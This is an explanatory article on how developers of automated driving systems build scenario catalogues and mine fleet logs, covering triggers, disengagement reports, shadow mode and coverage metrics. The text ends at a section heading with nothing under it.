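# Mining fleet logs for driving scenarios that expert-built catalogues miss

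## Scenario catalogues and what can be missing from them

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, software and actuators that drive a vehicle without a human at the controls. Before the system carries passengers, and again after any major software change, its developer has to show that it drives safely enough. Most developers now rely on scenario-based testing, in which engineers put the system through many short, specified traffic situations, mostly in simulation and less often on test tracks and public roads. They draw these tests from a scenario catalogue, a maintained list of the kinds of situation the system should be able to handle.

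Specialists wrote most of the catalogues now in use, working from traffic rules, crash records and hazard analysis. Test fleets and customer cars record far more driving than any specialist could watch, and some of it contains situations that are missing from the catalogues. A situation can be missing in at least four senses, which need different remedies.

### Why developers test by scenario

Serious crashes are so rare that the obvious alternative to scenario testing, driving the system and counting its crashes, requires a very long distance. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash in every 100 million kilometres, roughly the right order of magnitude for the United States. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a system exactly as dangerous as those drivers still has a 5% chance of covering 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A fleet therefore needs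 about 300 million fatality-free kilometres before its developer can claim, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than people. Showing that it is somewhat better takes far more. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review connected with the European research project SUNRISE, puts the requirement in the order of billions of kilometres. A large software update also weakens the evidence, since the earlier kilometres were driven with the old software.

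Scenario-based testing replaces distance with selection. At TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, set out how test results become an estimate of risk. For one scenario type C, the calculation is:

Risk(C) = E[n_C] · ∫ p(I(S)) · R(S) · p(S | S ∈ C) dS

E[n_C] is the exposure, the expected number of times the vehicle meets that type of situation per hour of driving. The integral runs over every version S of the situation. R(S) is 1 if the simulated system collides and 0 otherwise, p(I(S)) is the chance that the collision injures someone, and the last term weights each version by how often it occurs on real roads. A system that meets two cut-ins an hour and injures someone in one of every ten million cut-ins would cause one such injury per five million hours of driving.

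Adding up the risk from each scenario type gives an upper bound on the risk from everything in the catalogue, because types can overlap and some risk is then counted twice. The bound doesn't cover types that nobody listed, which add nothing to the sum however many people they would injure.

The European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles also rely heavily on traffic scenarios. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, prove that their virtual test tools are credible, and monitor performance after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, an archive of vehicle-regulation papers, the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured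 argument backed by evidence, than on strict pass/fail tests. It is therefore largely up to the manufacturer to argue that its own selection of scenarios is good enough.

### One cut-in at three levels of detail

A scenario is a short stretch of driving described by the road, the other road users, the conditions and how they all change over time. Engineers describe it from the position of one vehicle, the ego vehicle, which the system drives in a test. A scenario type is a class of scenarios that the catalogue treats as one kind. Types can overlap. For example, de Gelder and colleagues describe a car being overtaken in a tunnel, a scenario that belongs to "driving through a tunnel", "being overtaken" and "cut-in in front".

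Take the cut-in. A functional scenario describes it in words: on a motorway, a car in the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane, close ahead and travelling more slowly. A logical scenario gives parameters and ranges. The ego vehicle might travel at 20 to 60 km/h and the other car at 10 to 50 km/h, with a gap of 5 to 50 metres between them and a sideways speed of 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value: 60 km/h, 40 km/h, 15 metres, 1 metre per second, dry road, daylight. Only the concrete version can run in a simulator. (These numbers are illustrative. ISO 34501, the international vocabulary standard, also has an "abstract" level between the words and the ranges, as a comparison of terms by the European project Hi-Drive shows.)

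A logical cut-in scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers have to sample. They also have to trust that whoever wrote the ranges set sensible limits, and that the listed parameters are the ones that matter.

### How experts build catalogues

The US pre-crash typology is the closest thing to a standard list of how people crash. In *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007) used the 2004 General Estimates System, a national sample of police crash reports that represented about 5.9 million crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. They coded 46 situations, ordered them with contributing factors first, and assigned each crash to the first situation that fitted, so that no crash counted twice. A driver who loses control and then hits the car in front therefore counts under control loss. They reasoned that a device to prevent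 the crash would have to detect the loss of control, whatever the car hit next. They then merged some situations, leaving 37 types, one of them "other". The most frequent was "lead vehicle stopped", with 975,000 crashes a year.

Without "other", the list accounts for 99.4% of the crashes, but these are only crashes that human drivers had and police recorded. For 65% of the vehicles, the data do not show what the driver did to avoid the crash. Cut-ins have no entry of their own, and most would presumably fall under "vehicle(s) changing lanes – same direction".

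The UN list is much shorter and much more detailed. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping, in which the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead by itself. An annex names three critical scenarios: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead leaves the lane suddenly, or a vehicle ahead brakes hard. For each, the regulation uses a model of a "competent and careful" driver to separate the collisions the system must avoid from those that count as unpreventable.

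The illustrative cut-in shows how the first of the regulation's two driver models works. Timing starts when the other car has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking begins. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres in that time. Braking then builds to 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds, and the gap shrinks by about another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The model driver therefore needs about 10 metres to avoid the collision, so it would succeed from 15 metres but not from 8.

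Experts negotiated these boundaries. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* page lists papers from February 2020 in which Germany explained its reasons for the cut-in requirement, the manufacturers' association OICA proposed avoidance criteria, and China commented on the test specifications. The cut-in wording in Lexploria's copy of the regulation includes the condition that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The annex mentions road friction, curvature and lighting only as parameters that testers "could" add.

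ISO 34502, an international standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, starts from the driving task instead. The *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* review describes the standard's categories of perception, planning and control as risk- and function-oriented. The standard builds on a framework from the Japanese car manufacturers' association, in which engineers work out what could physically disturb each function. For example, low sun or spray can disturb perception, a cut-in can disturb planning, and a side wind or a slippery patch can disturb control. Of the catalogues here, this one comes closest to describing the automated vehicle as well as the traffic, though it describes such vehicles in general rather than any particular system.

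Of these catalogues, TNO's StreetWise relies most on data. Software detects simple activities in recorded driving, such as a lane change or a deceleration, and combines them into scenarios. It stores the scenarios' parameters, which TNO uses to estimate how often each scenario type occurs and how its parameter values are distributed. People still decide what the types are. De Gelder and colleagues describe five levels of maturity for a type, each with a knowledge side and a data side. At the lowest level, someone has thought of the type or noticed it on the road. At the third, engineers have written rules that find it automatically. The definition is stable and the statistics are accurate only at the fifth. Types at the third level or above cover most motorway driving, but many more are still needed for towns.

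Expert-built and data-derived catalogues differ in degree. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), from the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM, is at the expert end. It describes using "expert opinion" to generate scenarios by multiplying driving environments by manoeuvres by the events that precede collisions. The stated aim is to shrink the space of unknown scenarios. This step uses no observation data or probabilities, and frequencies come later. DGITM (2025) adds about ten "essential" scenarios that every system must face in testing. The American typology, by contrast, takes its frequencies from data, but analysts chose the categories and the order in which to apply them. It seems more useful to ask which parts of a catalogue came from data (the types, the ranges or the frequencies) than to label the whole catalogue expert-built or data-derived.

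### What recordings contain

Scenario mining uses two kinds of recording. Naturalistic driving data are recordings of ordinary human driving made with instrumented cars, drones or roadside cameras. A fleet log is a test or deployed vehicle's record of its sensor data, software outputs and motion.

Naturalistic data are good for measuring ranges and frequencies, such as how closely people cut in and how often. In drone or roadside footage, every visible vehicle can take the role of the ego vehicle, so one busy junction yields many scenarios. But such data record people driving among people, so they cannot show how an automated system would have responded or how other drivers behave around a driverless car. A drone records one site, and only in weather it can fly in, while a car with only forward-facing sensors misses traffic that approaches from the side. Naturalistic data also capture few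 rare events, and de Gelder and colleagues note that it is still not unusual to meet a scenario for the first time after millions of kilometres.

Fleet logs can include records of what the system perceived, planned and did, which naturalistic data lack. Engineers can use these records to tell a difficult situation from an ordinary one that the software handled badly. But a log covers only the places where the fleet drives, and often only the moments that some rule selected for storage. If a safety driver takes over, the log does not show whether the system would have crashed.

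StreetWise works from object lists, which record the type, distance and speed of each detected object, to save space and protect suppliers' methods. These lists take up about a hundredth of the space of raw sensor data, but they omit any object that the recording car failed to detect. They also omit the glare that hid it, unless the engineers kept the images or logged the light. Pooling sources does not automatically cancel their weaknesses, because each source samples traffic differently and a naive mixture gives the wrong frequencies.

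### Four senses of "missing"

People who say that a catalogue missed something may mean any of four things.

A scenario type is missing when the catalogue has no entry for the situation. For example, the three scenarios in the UN annex all concern another vehicle's manoeuvre, so a ladder falling off a van fits none of them. Most people think of this kind of gap when they imagine mining fleet logs.

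A **missing combination** occurs when a catalogue includes a scenario type but covers too narrow a range of values or never combines certain conditions. For example, it may include cut-ins with gaps down to 10 metres when drivers in some city leave only 6, or it may include cut-ins, wet roads and curves but no cut-in on a wet curve.

A catalogue can include a scenario's type and cover its parameter values, yet omit the feature that makes the system fail. For example, the cutting-in vehicle might be a low flatbed trailer that the detector mistakes for empty road. The review *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* uses colour as an example. A complete description must include the colour of the vehicle ahead if the system's response depends on it, and can omit it otherwise. Whether a description is complete therefore depends partly on the system under test.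 A coverage metric that counts only the catalogue's own fields will not detect this gap.

In a **lapsed pass**, the catalogue describes the situation well enough and the system passed the test, but a later release fails it. For example, retraining a neural network to handle construction sites better may make it slightly worse at cut-ins. The catalogue needs no new entry, but the test result is out of date.

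The boundaries between these kinds of gap are not sharp. If an editor makes "cut-in on a wet curve" its own type, a missing combination becomes a missing type, though nothing on the road has changed. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. A search for unfamiliar recordings can find a missing type, but it may overlook a missing detail because the recording looks like many other cut-ins. It does not help with a lapsed pass, which requires running the old tests again.

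### Traffic or failure

The failure structure of a software release, meaning the pattern of conditions under which it fails, need not follow the borders between scenario types. If a release misjudges the distance to flatbed trailers when the sun is low behind them, it will fail in a few cut-ins, a few motorway merges and a few approaches to a queue, but pass nearly all the other scenarios of each type. An engineer who sorts the results by traffic type will see three small failure rates, although one fault causes all of them.

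De Gelder and colleagues point out that people write requirements in terms of symbols such as "pedestrian", while a neural network that detects objects works on patterns of pixels and has no such concept. They propose to keep testing at the level of symbols, on inputs that are likely to occur in the real world. Whether that is enough is debatable, and depends on whether a catalogue should follow how traffic is organised or how the system fails.

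The first argument for basing a catalogue on traffic is that situations such as cut-ins persist from one software release to the next, so the same catalogue can serve every manufacturer and let a regulator compare them. Without access to the software, anyone can measure how often cut-ins happen, a number the risk calculation needs. DGITM adds that non-experts can understand familiar driving scenarios, much as they can understand a driving licence exam. Such a catalogue also doesn't require anyone to know the system's faults in advance, which is an advantage when the tests are supposed to find them.

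The argument for defining scenarios by where the system fails is that a test is useful for what it reveals. A thousand cut-ins that the system handles identically reveal about as much as one, while an entry that groups trailers with hatchbacks can hide a fault that affects only one of them, because their results are averaged. Builders of traffic catalogues already partly accept this argument. StreetWise allows a separate type for cut-ins that require braking, because the system should behave differently there. An older list by General Motors, which Najm and colleagues reproduce, has 44 types of crash involving human drivers, including one, called "New", for crashes that might not have happened without a new safety technology. A learned driving system could fill that entry with faults that no human driver has, and engineers would have to subdivide it again each time a release changed those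 faults.

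## Deciding what to record: disengagements, shadow mode and other triggers

Software in the vehicle discards nearly all of the driving data before engineers compare the logs with the catalogue, so they can't find missing scenarios that appeared only in the discarded data. Triggers are the rules or models that select which moments of driving to store or upload.

### Why a fleet cannot keep everything

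A test car carries cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance). If each car's sensors together produce a gigabyte a second, 1,000 cars driving two hours a day will produce 7.2 million gigabytes daily. Customer cars have fewer sensors and compress their video, but there are many more of these cars, and they have to send their clips over mobile or home networks.

More storage would be a poor remedy, because most of the data would be repetitive. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) points out that common situations dominate recordings while rare and dangerous ones are sparse, and argues that the car should decide what to keep as it drives. Typically the car writes its latest data to a buffer that it continually overwrites. When a trigger fires, the car saves the buffer and the next few seconds as a clip. A short buffer can miss the cause of an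 event. If a cyclist disappeared behind a van 20 seconds before the driver took over, a clip from a ten-second buffer will show a takeover with no visible cause.

Many triggers use only the current data. They may apply a fixed rule to a raw signal, search for something a person can name, such as a ladder on the road, or fire when behaviour differs from what engineers expected. A braking rule, for example, will keep storing clips of the same roadworks even if the developer already has many. Other triggers, such as novelty scores, compare the current data with data the developer already has.

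### Takeovers by a human

A disengagement is an unplanned switch from automated to human control. It is easy to detect, and it shows that a trained person watching the road thought something was wrong, which no sensor measures.

Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich studied such takeovers in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (2026). In September 2025 they ran a converted Volkswagen van on a fixed suburban route with city streets, rural road and a stretch of motorway. The van used an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. In 26 rides over 236 km, people took over 30 times, or about once every 13 minutes. An expert then reviewed the logs and assigned each takeover a main cause.

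| Main cause | Takeovers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | The system lost eight objects it had been tracking and misread four traffic lights |
| Planning | 8 | The van got stuck behind stationary vehicles six times and met two dangers hidden by other traffic |
| Over-cautious human | 6 | The safety driver intervened although the system was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | The link between the software and the vehicle failed |
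| Localisation | 1 | The estimated position drifted by about 2 metres on the motorway |

Seegert and colleagues also graded each event on a five-level scale. The top level covers critical failures, where a crash was highly probable without the takeover. The other levels are precautionary takeovers, where the system was misbehaving but would probably have recovered; traffic violations; deadlocks, where the van had stopped safely but couldn't continue; and needless interventions. Counting the 30 events without grading them would give them all equal weight.

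Few of these events look like missing scenario types. In one, the system lost track of a bus directly ahead and the planner accelerated towards it. A vehicle ahead is among the most basic catalogue entries, so whatever caused the system to lose the bus is more likely to be a missing detail than a missing scenario type. The traffic lights were ordinary too. The van passed 312 of 316 (98.7%) without a takeover, but the other four still produced more than a tenth of all disengagements. Takeovers seem more useful for finding software failures than for finding traffic scenarios that nobody has listed, though data from one vehicle on one route can't establish this.

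Whether drivers take over also depends on how much they trust the system. Five of the six needless interventions happened as the van approached an object it had already detected, and Seegert and colleagues suspect that the drivers doubted its perception. A driver who trusts the system too much would bias the data the other way, by not taking over in situations that an engineer would have wanted to see.

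### California's disengagement reports

Until 2026, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements every year, and many research papers have studied these reports. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. Companies applied this definition differently. According to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out of its reports the cases where nothing bad would have followed.

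Khan and colleagues analysed the 14,778 disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers initiated about 86% of the disengagements, often out of caution. Companies reused their wording so often that the number of distinct descriptions was only 4% of the number of reports. Apple alone filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. In an earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise, Boggs, Arvin and Khattak set aside about 147,000 of 159,840 disengagements because two companies had described every human-initiated one only as "operator takeover".

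Statistics from such data are fragile. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of reports in which companies blamed planning fell from 30% to 9%, while the share blaming prediction, the forecasting of what other road users will do, rose from 19% to 30%. Khan and colleagues attribute shifts of this kind to companies joining and leaving, and to changes in where the cars drove, in the software and in how companies described events. The fall therefore doesn't show that planning had become easy. A report also contains only a sentence or two and no sensor data, so nobody outside the company could reconstruct the scenario from it.

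California has dropped disengagement reporting. The new rules, which the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), instead require data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, though some provisions take effect later than others. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reports offered no meaningful safety insight because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The old legal definition was narrower than that, so people had evidently come to read it loosely. A takeover by a test driver now counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

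The change should filter out many overcautious takeovers, but it may also filter out useful cases. When the Munich van waited behind parked vehicles, its software was arguably working as designed, so a takeover there might not count as a response to a system failure. It wouldn't count as an immobilisation either, because that category covers only vehicles operating without a driver. The DMV also withdrew a proposal that companies describe what caused each hard-braking event. Companies can still log every takeover for themselves, so outside researchers lose the most.

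### Triggers that need no takeover

The simplest alternative is to store a clip whenever the car brakes harder than, say, 4 m/s² or swerves abruptly. This rule needs no neural network and works whoever is driving. But it also fires when a car brakes correctly for a child's ball, and it misses anything that a prompt driver handles smoothly. In the cut-in at 15 metres with a closing speed of 20 km/h, a driver who starts braking after 1.15 seconds has 8.6 metres left and can avoid contact by slowing at less than 2 m/s². Searching for close cut-ins by braking force will therefore miss this one.

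Disagreement between sensors gives an earlier warning. If the radar detects an object and the camera doesn't, at least one of them is probably wrong, whatever the car then does. Su, writing for the Chinese car site 42HOW, reports that Tesla used this mismatch as a trigger, and used another when the outline of a detected object jittered from frame to frame. Su also reports that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a computer-vision conference in 2021 that the company had developed 221 triggers. It seems that no single rule was enough, but the total doesn't show how many clips each trigger produced or how many of those were useful.

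Engineers can also record moments when a network has low confidence, for example when it scores an object 0.50 as a pedestrian and 0.45 as a signpost. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of difficulty, provided the scores roughly match how often the network is right. But the network only scores objects it detects, so if it mistakes a low flatbed trailer for empty road, there is no low score to trigger a recording.

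A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its requests for remote help are the closest equivalent to disengagements. The California DMV distinguishes remote drivers, who can drive the vehicle, from remote assistants, who give guidance while the vehicle stays in control. A request marks a moment when the software could not decide what to do, and the assistant's answer serves as a rough label for the clip. In Munich, a remote operator resolved five of the deadlocks. Requests should work well in such situations because the car can detect that it has no way forward, but a car that has misread the scene may not detect that it needs help. Seegert and colleagues counted only takeovers that people initiated, because their system could not detect when it was outside its limits. The assistant can also be wrong, as happened when one robotaxi encountered a school bus.

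### Two models, one road

In *Arguing Machines* (2019), Fridman, Ding and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two driving systems could reveal difficult moments without access to either system's inner workings. One system was Tesla's original Autopilot, and the other was a neural network that the researchers trained to steer from a forward-facing camera, using 420 hours of driving under Autopilot control.

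They compared the two steering angles 30 times a second, capping each angle at 10 degrees to either side and rescaling the range to run from −1 to 1. They added up the differences over one second and flagged the moment if the sum exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 10 worked best, which corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees over the second.

To test the flags, Fridman and colleagues used 6,500 occasions when Autopilot had disengaged or its driver had taken over. They sampled equal numbers of one-second windows from the periods around these events, from five seconds before to one second after, and from other driving. The function classified 90.4% of the windows correctly. In their abstract, they describe this as predicting 90.4% of the disengagements that people had labelled as challenging, but the experiment measured accuracy across both kinds of window and treated every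 disengagement as a sign of difficulty.

The two kinds of window are far from balanced on a real road. If all 6,500 disengagements fell within the 420 hours, the six-second periods around them would add up to about 11 hours, or 2.6% of the driving. If the function misclassified 9.6% of each kind of window, it would correctly flag about 10 hours and wrongly flag about 39, so roughly four-fifths of the flagged driving would be uneventful. Flagging would still usefully raise the share of driving that is close to a disengagement from one second in 39 to one in five, though that is far lower than "90.4%" suggests.

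### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, driving software runs without controlling the car, and engineers compare its choices with what the driver did. Developers can run it on customer cars during normal driving, which covers much more road than a test fleet does.

The software receives the same camera images, radar returns and speed readings that it would have if it were driving. From these it plans a path, for example the positions it would want the car to occupy over the next three seconds. The car stores that plan, and three seconds later it knows where the human went. Write p(τ) for the position planned for τ seconds ahead, and d(τ) for the position the car really reached. The trigger computes the largest distance between them:

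D = max |p(τ) − d(τ)|, for τ from 0 to 3 seconds

If D exceeds a threshold, the car saves the clip and uploads it when it has a connection. Suppose the software plans to hold 50 km/h, but the driver brakes at 3 m/s². The planned car is 6 metres ahead of the real one after two seconds and 13.5 metres ahead after three. A threshold of 5 metres catches this, but it is far too large for sideways differences, where half a metre can separate a safe pass from a collision, so the two directions need separate thresholds.

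A large D shows only that the software and the driver differed. The driver may have been at fault, or neither may have been. Cui Dixiao, a chief scientist whom Su interviewed, gives the example of a driver who coasts to save fuel when the software would not have. Even when the software is wrong, the path does not show which part failed. If the planner would have braked for no apparent reason, the detector may have reported an obstacle that wasn't there, or the predictor may have wrongly forecast that a neighbouring car would cut in. Su reports that engineers have to trace the error through the log by hand, and that many of the clips turn out to be useless as examples of bad planning.

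A more basic limit is that when the software would have acted differently from the driver, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Suppose the software would have changed lanes but the driver stayed put. The log shows how the car behind in the next lane behaved when nobody moved in front of it, but engineers need to know how it would have behaved if somebody had. The problem is milder when the software would only have braked later than the driver, because a van ahead seldom reacts to the car behind it. Engineers can then replay the van's recorded movement and check whether the planned path would have hit it.

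Ordinary shadow mode doesn't test whether the software can recover from a position that its own earlier decisions created, because every new plan starts from wherever the human has driven the car.

In 2015, Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, proposed a reply called virtual assessment of automation in field operation. The software drives a virtual copy of the car through a simulation built from what the real car's sensors detect. The virtual car can take a different path from the real one, and engineers can see whether it comes close to hitting anything. They can also use later measurements to correct earlier ones. For example, if the real car identifies an object with certainty once it gets close, the object was presumably there a few seconds earlier, when the software overlooked it. Cheng Wang and Winner developed the idea further as silent testing,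 which uses such parallel simulation to pick out critical scenarios. A virtual near miss is a better reason to keep a clip than a difference in path, since two good drivers can easily choose different paths.

Both methods still need an assumption about how everyone else would behave. If the other vehicles replay their recorded movements, the car behind may drive straight through the virtual one. If a model controls them, the result depends on whether the model brakes as real people do. The sensors also record only what is visible from the real car, and a virtual car one lane over might have had a view of a pedestrian whom the real car never recorded. The simulation is therefore most believable in the first few seconds, before the two cars have moved far apart. Waymo's simulated disengagements and the Munich expert's judgement that the van "would have recovered" raised the same question about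 how others would have reacted.

Developers can also use shadow mode to run a new release silently and check whether a new function has side effects, as Cui Dixiao also told Su. This mostly avoids the problem of judging the driver. Comparing the new release with the one already on the road should help to find lapsed passes, which are situations that the old version handled and the new one would not.

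### What a tighter threshold loses

People have to look at many of these clips, at least until software can sort them reliably. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive two hours a day and fire a trigger every ten minutes, producing 12,000 clips a day. At two minutes per clip, reviewing them all would take 400 hours, or a full working day for 50 people.

The obvious response is to tighten the threshold. In this made-up example, the trigger is the sideways distance between the planned and driven paths, and 120 of the 12,000 clips show a real software fault.

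| Threshold | Clips per day | Hours of review | Faults kept | Faults lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 12,000 | 400 | 120 | 0 |
| 1 m | 3,600 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 2 m | 600 | 20 | 45 | 75 |

With the 2-metre threshold, reviewers find a fault in one clip out of 13, up from one in 100, but they never see the 75 faults that the cars stopped uploading. Those faults are unlikely to be a random selection. If the software would pass a cyclist at 0.9 metres where the driver leaves 1.7, the paths differ by only 0.8 metres, so the cars stop uploading the clip at the second threshold. A harmless 3-metre difference over which lane to use on an empty road exceeds all three thresholds, so the cars still upload that clip.

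One precaution is to keep a small sample of clips from below the threshold. With the threshold at 1 metre, the cars could still upload 1% of the clips between 0.5 and 1 metre. That adds 84 clips and less than three hours of review a day, and it should turn up about nine of the lost faults in a month. That is too few to fix everything in that band, but enough to estimate how many faults the tighter threshold misses.

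Reis and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy: making the threshold depend on what the developer already has. The car would hold a compact summary of the collected data and a target for what the dataset should contain. It would keep a clip only if adding it brought the summary closer to the target. Clips of roadworks would be valuable at first and nearly worthless after the thousandth example. The scheme handles repetition well, but someone still has to write the target. If the target is a list of known scenario types and the number of examples wanted of each, the fleet will fill in the existing catalogue efficiently but may discard scenarios the catalogue lacks.

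### What no trigger catches

Every trigger that relies on disagreement fails to detect shared mistakes. If the driver and the software both follow the car ahead too closely, their paths coincide and shadow mode records nothing. It also records nothing if neither notices a pedestrian in dark clothing and both paths happen to miss the pedestrian.

Software models also share mistakes with one another. Before applying their method to driving, Fridman and colleagues tested it on photographs with two well-known image classifiers. The main one was wrong on 25.2% of the pictures. When the researchers assumed that a person would correct every picture on which the two disagreed, 10.7% were still wrong, because both classifiers had given the same incorrect answer. Disagreement therefore missed about 42% of the main classifier's errors. The two had learned from the same set of images, which probably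 led them to share more errors. The steering experiment had a similar weakness, because the second system had learned to steer from Autopilot's driving and may well have picked up some of Autopilot's bad habits.

Other errors don't affect how the car moves. Su describes a detector that briefly loses an object while the tracking software fills the gap, so the car still drives correctly. Some companies look for sudden jumps between the two stages, although Su calls this laborious. These lapses are worth finding because a longer one could lead to an incident like the one with the Munich bus.

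When a car with nobody aboard misreads a situation with high confidence, it may drive on without braking or requesting help, leaving no internal sign of the error. If anyone notices, it will be someone outside the car. California's new rules let police issue a notice of noncompliance when an automated vehicle commits a moving violation. Such a notice could lead engineers to a log that no trigger selected, if the car still has it.

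Developers can also record at random. If the fleet of 1,000 cars keeps a random 0.1% of its driving, reviewers get two extra hours of it a day. That is enough to reveal a mistake the software makes several times an hour. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours would happen twice a day across the fleet but appear in the sample only about once every 500 days, and the reviewer could still miss it.

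## Matching logs against the existing catalogue

The simplest way to look for gaps in a catalogue is to label every moment of recorded driving that fits one of its entries, then examine what is left over. The remainder should contain whatever the catalogue lacks. It also contains ordinary driving that the labelling software failed to recognise, and its size depends on how broadly the entries are worded.

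### A cut-in written as a rule

Software can't search for "a car moves in close ahead" until someone turns the phrase into conditions on measured quantities. In TNO's method, which de Gelder, Manders and colleagues (2020) set out in *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, the software tags each vehicle's activities at each moment and looks for particular combinations of tags in a particular order. For a cut-in, two sets of conditions have to hold, one straight after the other:

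1. On a motorway, the ego vehicle keeps its lane while another vehicle changes lane.
2. All of that is still true, and the other vehicle has become the leader. It is ahead of the ego vehicle and inside its lane, no other vehicle there is nearer, and the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed is below a set time limit.

Suppose the limit is 2 seconds. The earlier example, a car moving in 15 metres ahead of an ego vehicle at 60 km/h, has a time gap of 0.9 seconds and matches. If the same car moves in 40 metres ahead, the time gap is 2.4 seconds and the manoeuvre does not match.

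De Gelder and colleagues tried this on four hours of mostly motorway driving, recorded by a car with three radars and a camera. The rule found 33 of the 36 cut-ins and reported three that hadn't happened. These errors came from the measurements rather than the rule's logic. Two of the missed cars came out of the sensors' blind spot, and another vehicle hid the third. All three false reports came from errors in measuring the distance to the lane lines.

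### How thresholds and tracking create false gaps

There is no standard definition of a cut-in. In *Why Studying Cut-ins?*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) varied the largest gap that counted as a cut-in across 3,787 lane changes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They found 458 cut-ins with a limit of 10 metres and 1,395 with a limit of 30 metres. An earlier study had used a limit of 75 metres.

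Suppose a catalogue has an entry for cut-ins and the tagging rule uses the 10-metre limit. The 937 lane changes between 10 and 30 metres don't match that entry. Unless another entry matches them, they go into the remainder and look like scenarios the catalogue lacks. This is a false gap, because the experts who built the catalogue would have called many of them cut-ins.

Other rules leave out different events. *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (2020) counts only cars that come from the left lane and then stay in front for at least 2 seconds. This excludes a driver who crosses the ego vehicle's lane in one second to reach an exit, which is probably one of the cut-ins an automated vehicle most needs to handle. Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic lane change scenario extraction and generation of scenarios in OpenX format*,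 mark a cut-in once the other car is in the ego vehicle's lane and within half a metre laterally of its path. This rule may miss a car that moves in and then drives well off-centre.

Tracking errors cause similar problems. Tracking software gives each object an identity number, and if it loses a car for a moment, it may give the same car a new number. If this happens just after a lane change, a rule that needs one vehicle to change lane and then become the leader will not match, because the leader appears to be a different vehicle.

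Errors can also hide real gaps in the catalogue. If the sensors miss a low trailer, the log shows an empty lane, which matches an entry for driving with nobody ahead, so that moment never reaches the remainder. The remainder is therefore more reliable for finding tagging faults than for finding missing scenarios.

### Four measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of some stated set of conditions or driving time that a catalogue accounts for. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, define it in four ways. The first checks the collected scenarios against the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is supposed to drive. N(L, C) is the number of scenarios of type C that carry tag L, and n is the number of examples wanted for each pairing:

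Tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of types)

If a team wants ten cut-ins in rain and ten after dark, and has 25 and 4, its coverage is (10 + 4)/20, or 70%. Each count is capped at n, here 10, so the extra cut-ins in rain don't make up for the missing ones after dark.

The other three measures check the catalogue against the recordings. For time coverage, M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at moment t:

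Time coverage = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of moments)

One measure of coverage is the share of moments in the log that match at least n catalogue entries, so n = 1 counts every moment that matches any entry. Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. The analyst decides who is relevant, for example everyone who comes within 50 metres of the recording vehicle. Actor-over-time coverage is the share of each road user's relevant time that some scenario accounts for, averaged over all relevant road users. A car that matched an entry while far away but matched nothing once it was close lowers this average, even though actor coverage counts it as covered.

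De Gelder and colleagues applied the measures to highD. They treated each vehicle in the footage as the ego vehicle once, which gave 109,986 short recordings, and searched these for ten scenario types. They found more than 200,000 scenarios. "Leading vehicle cruising" was the most common, with 102,308, and "merging into an occupied lane" was the rarest, with 819. They also found 2,992 cut-ins, well above any count by Lu and colleagues, who had used the same dataset with different rules and exclusions.

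About 75% of the moments matched at least one of the ten types. In the other 25%, either nobody else was around or nobody was doing anything on the list. De Gelder and colleagues point out that one extra type, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise time coverage to 100%.

### Why 100% can mean nothing

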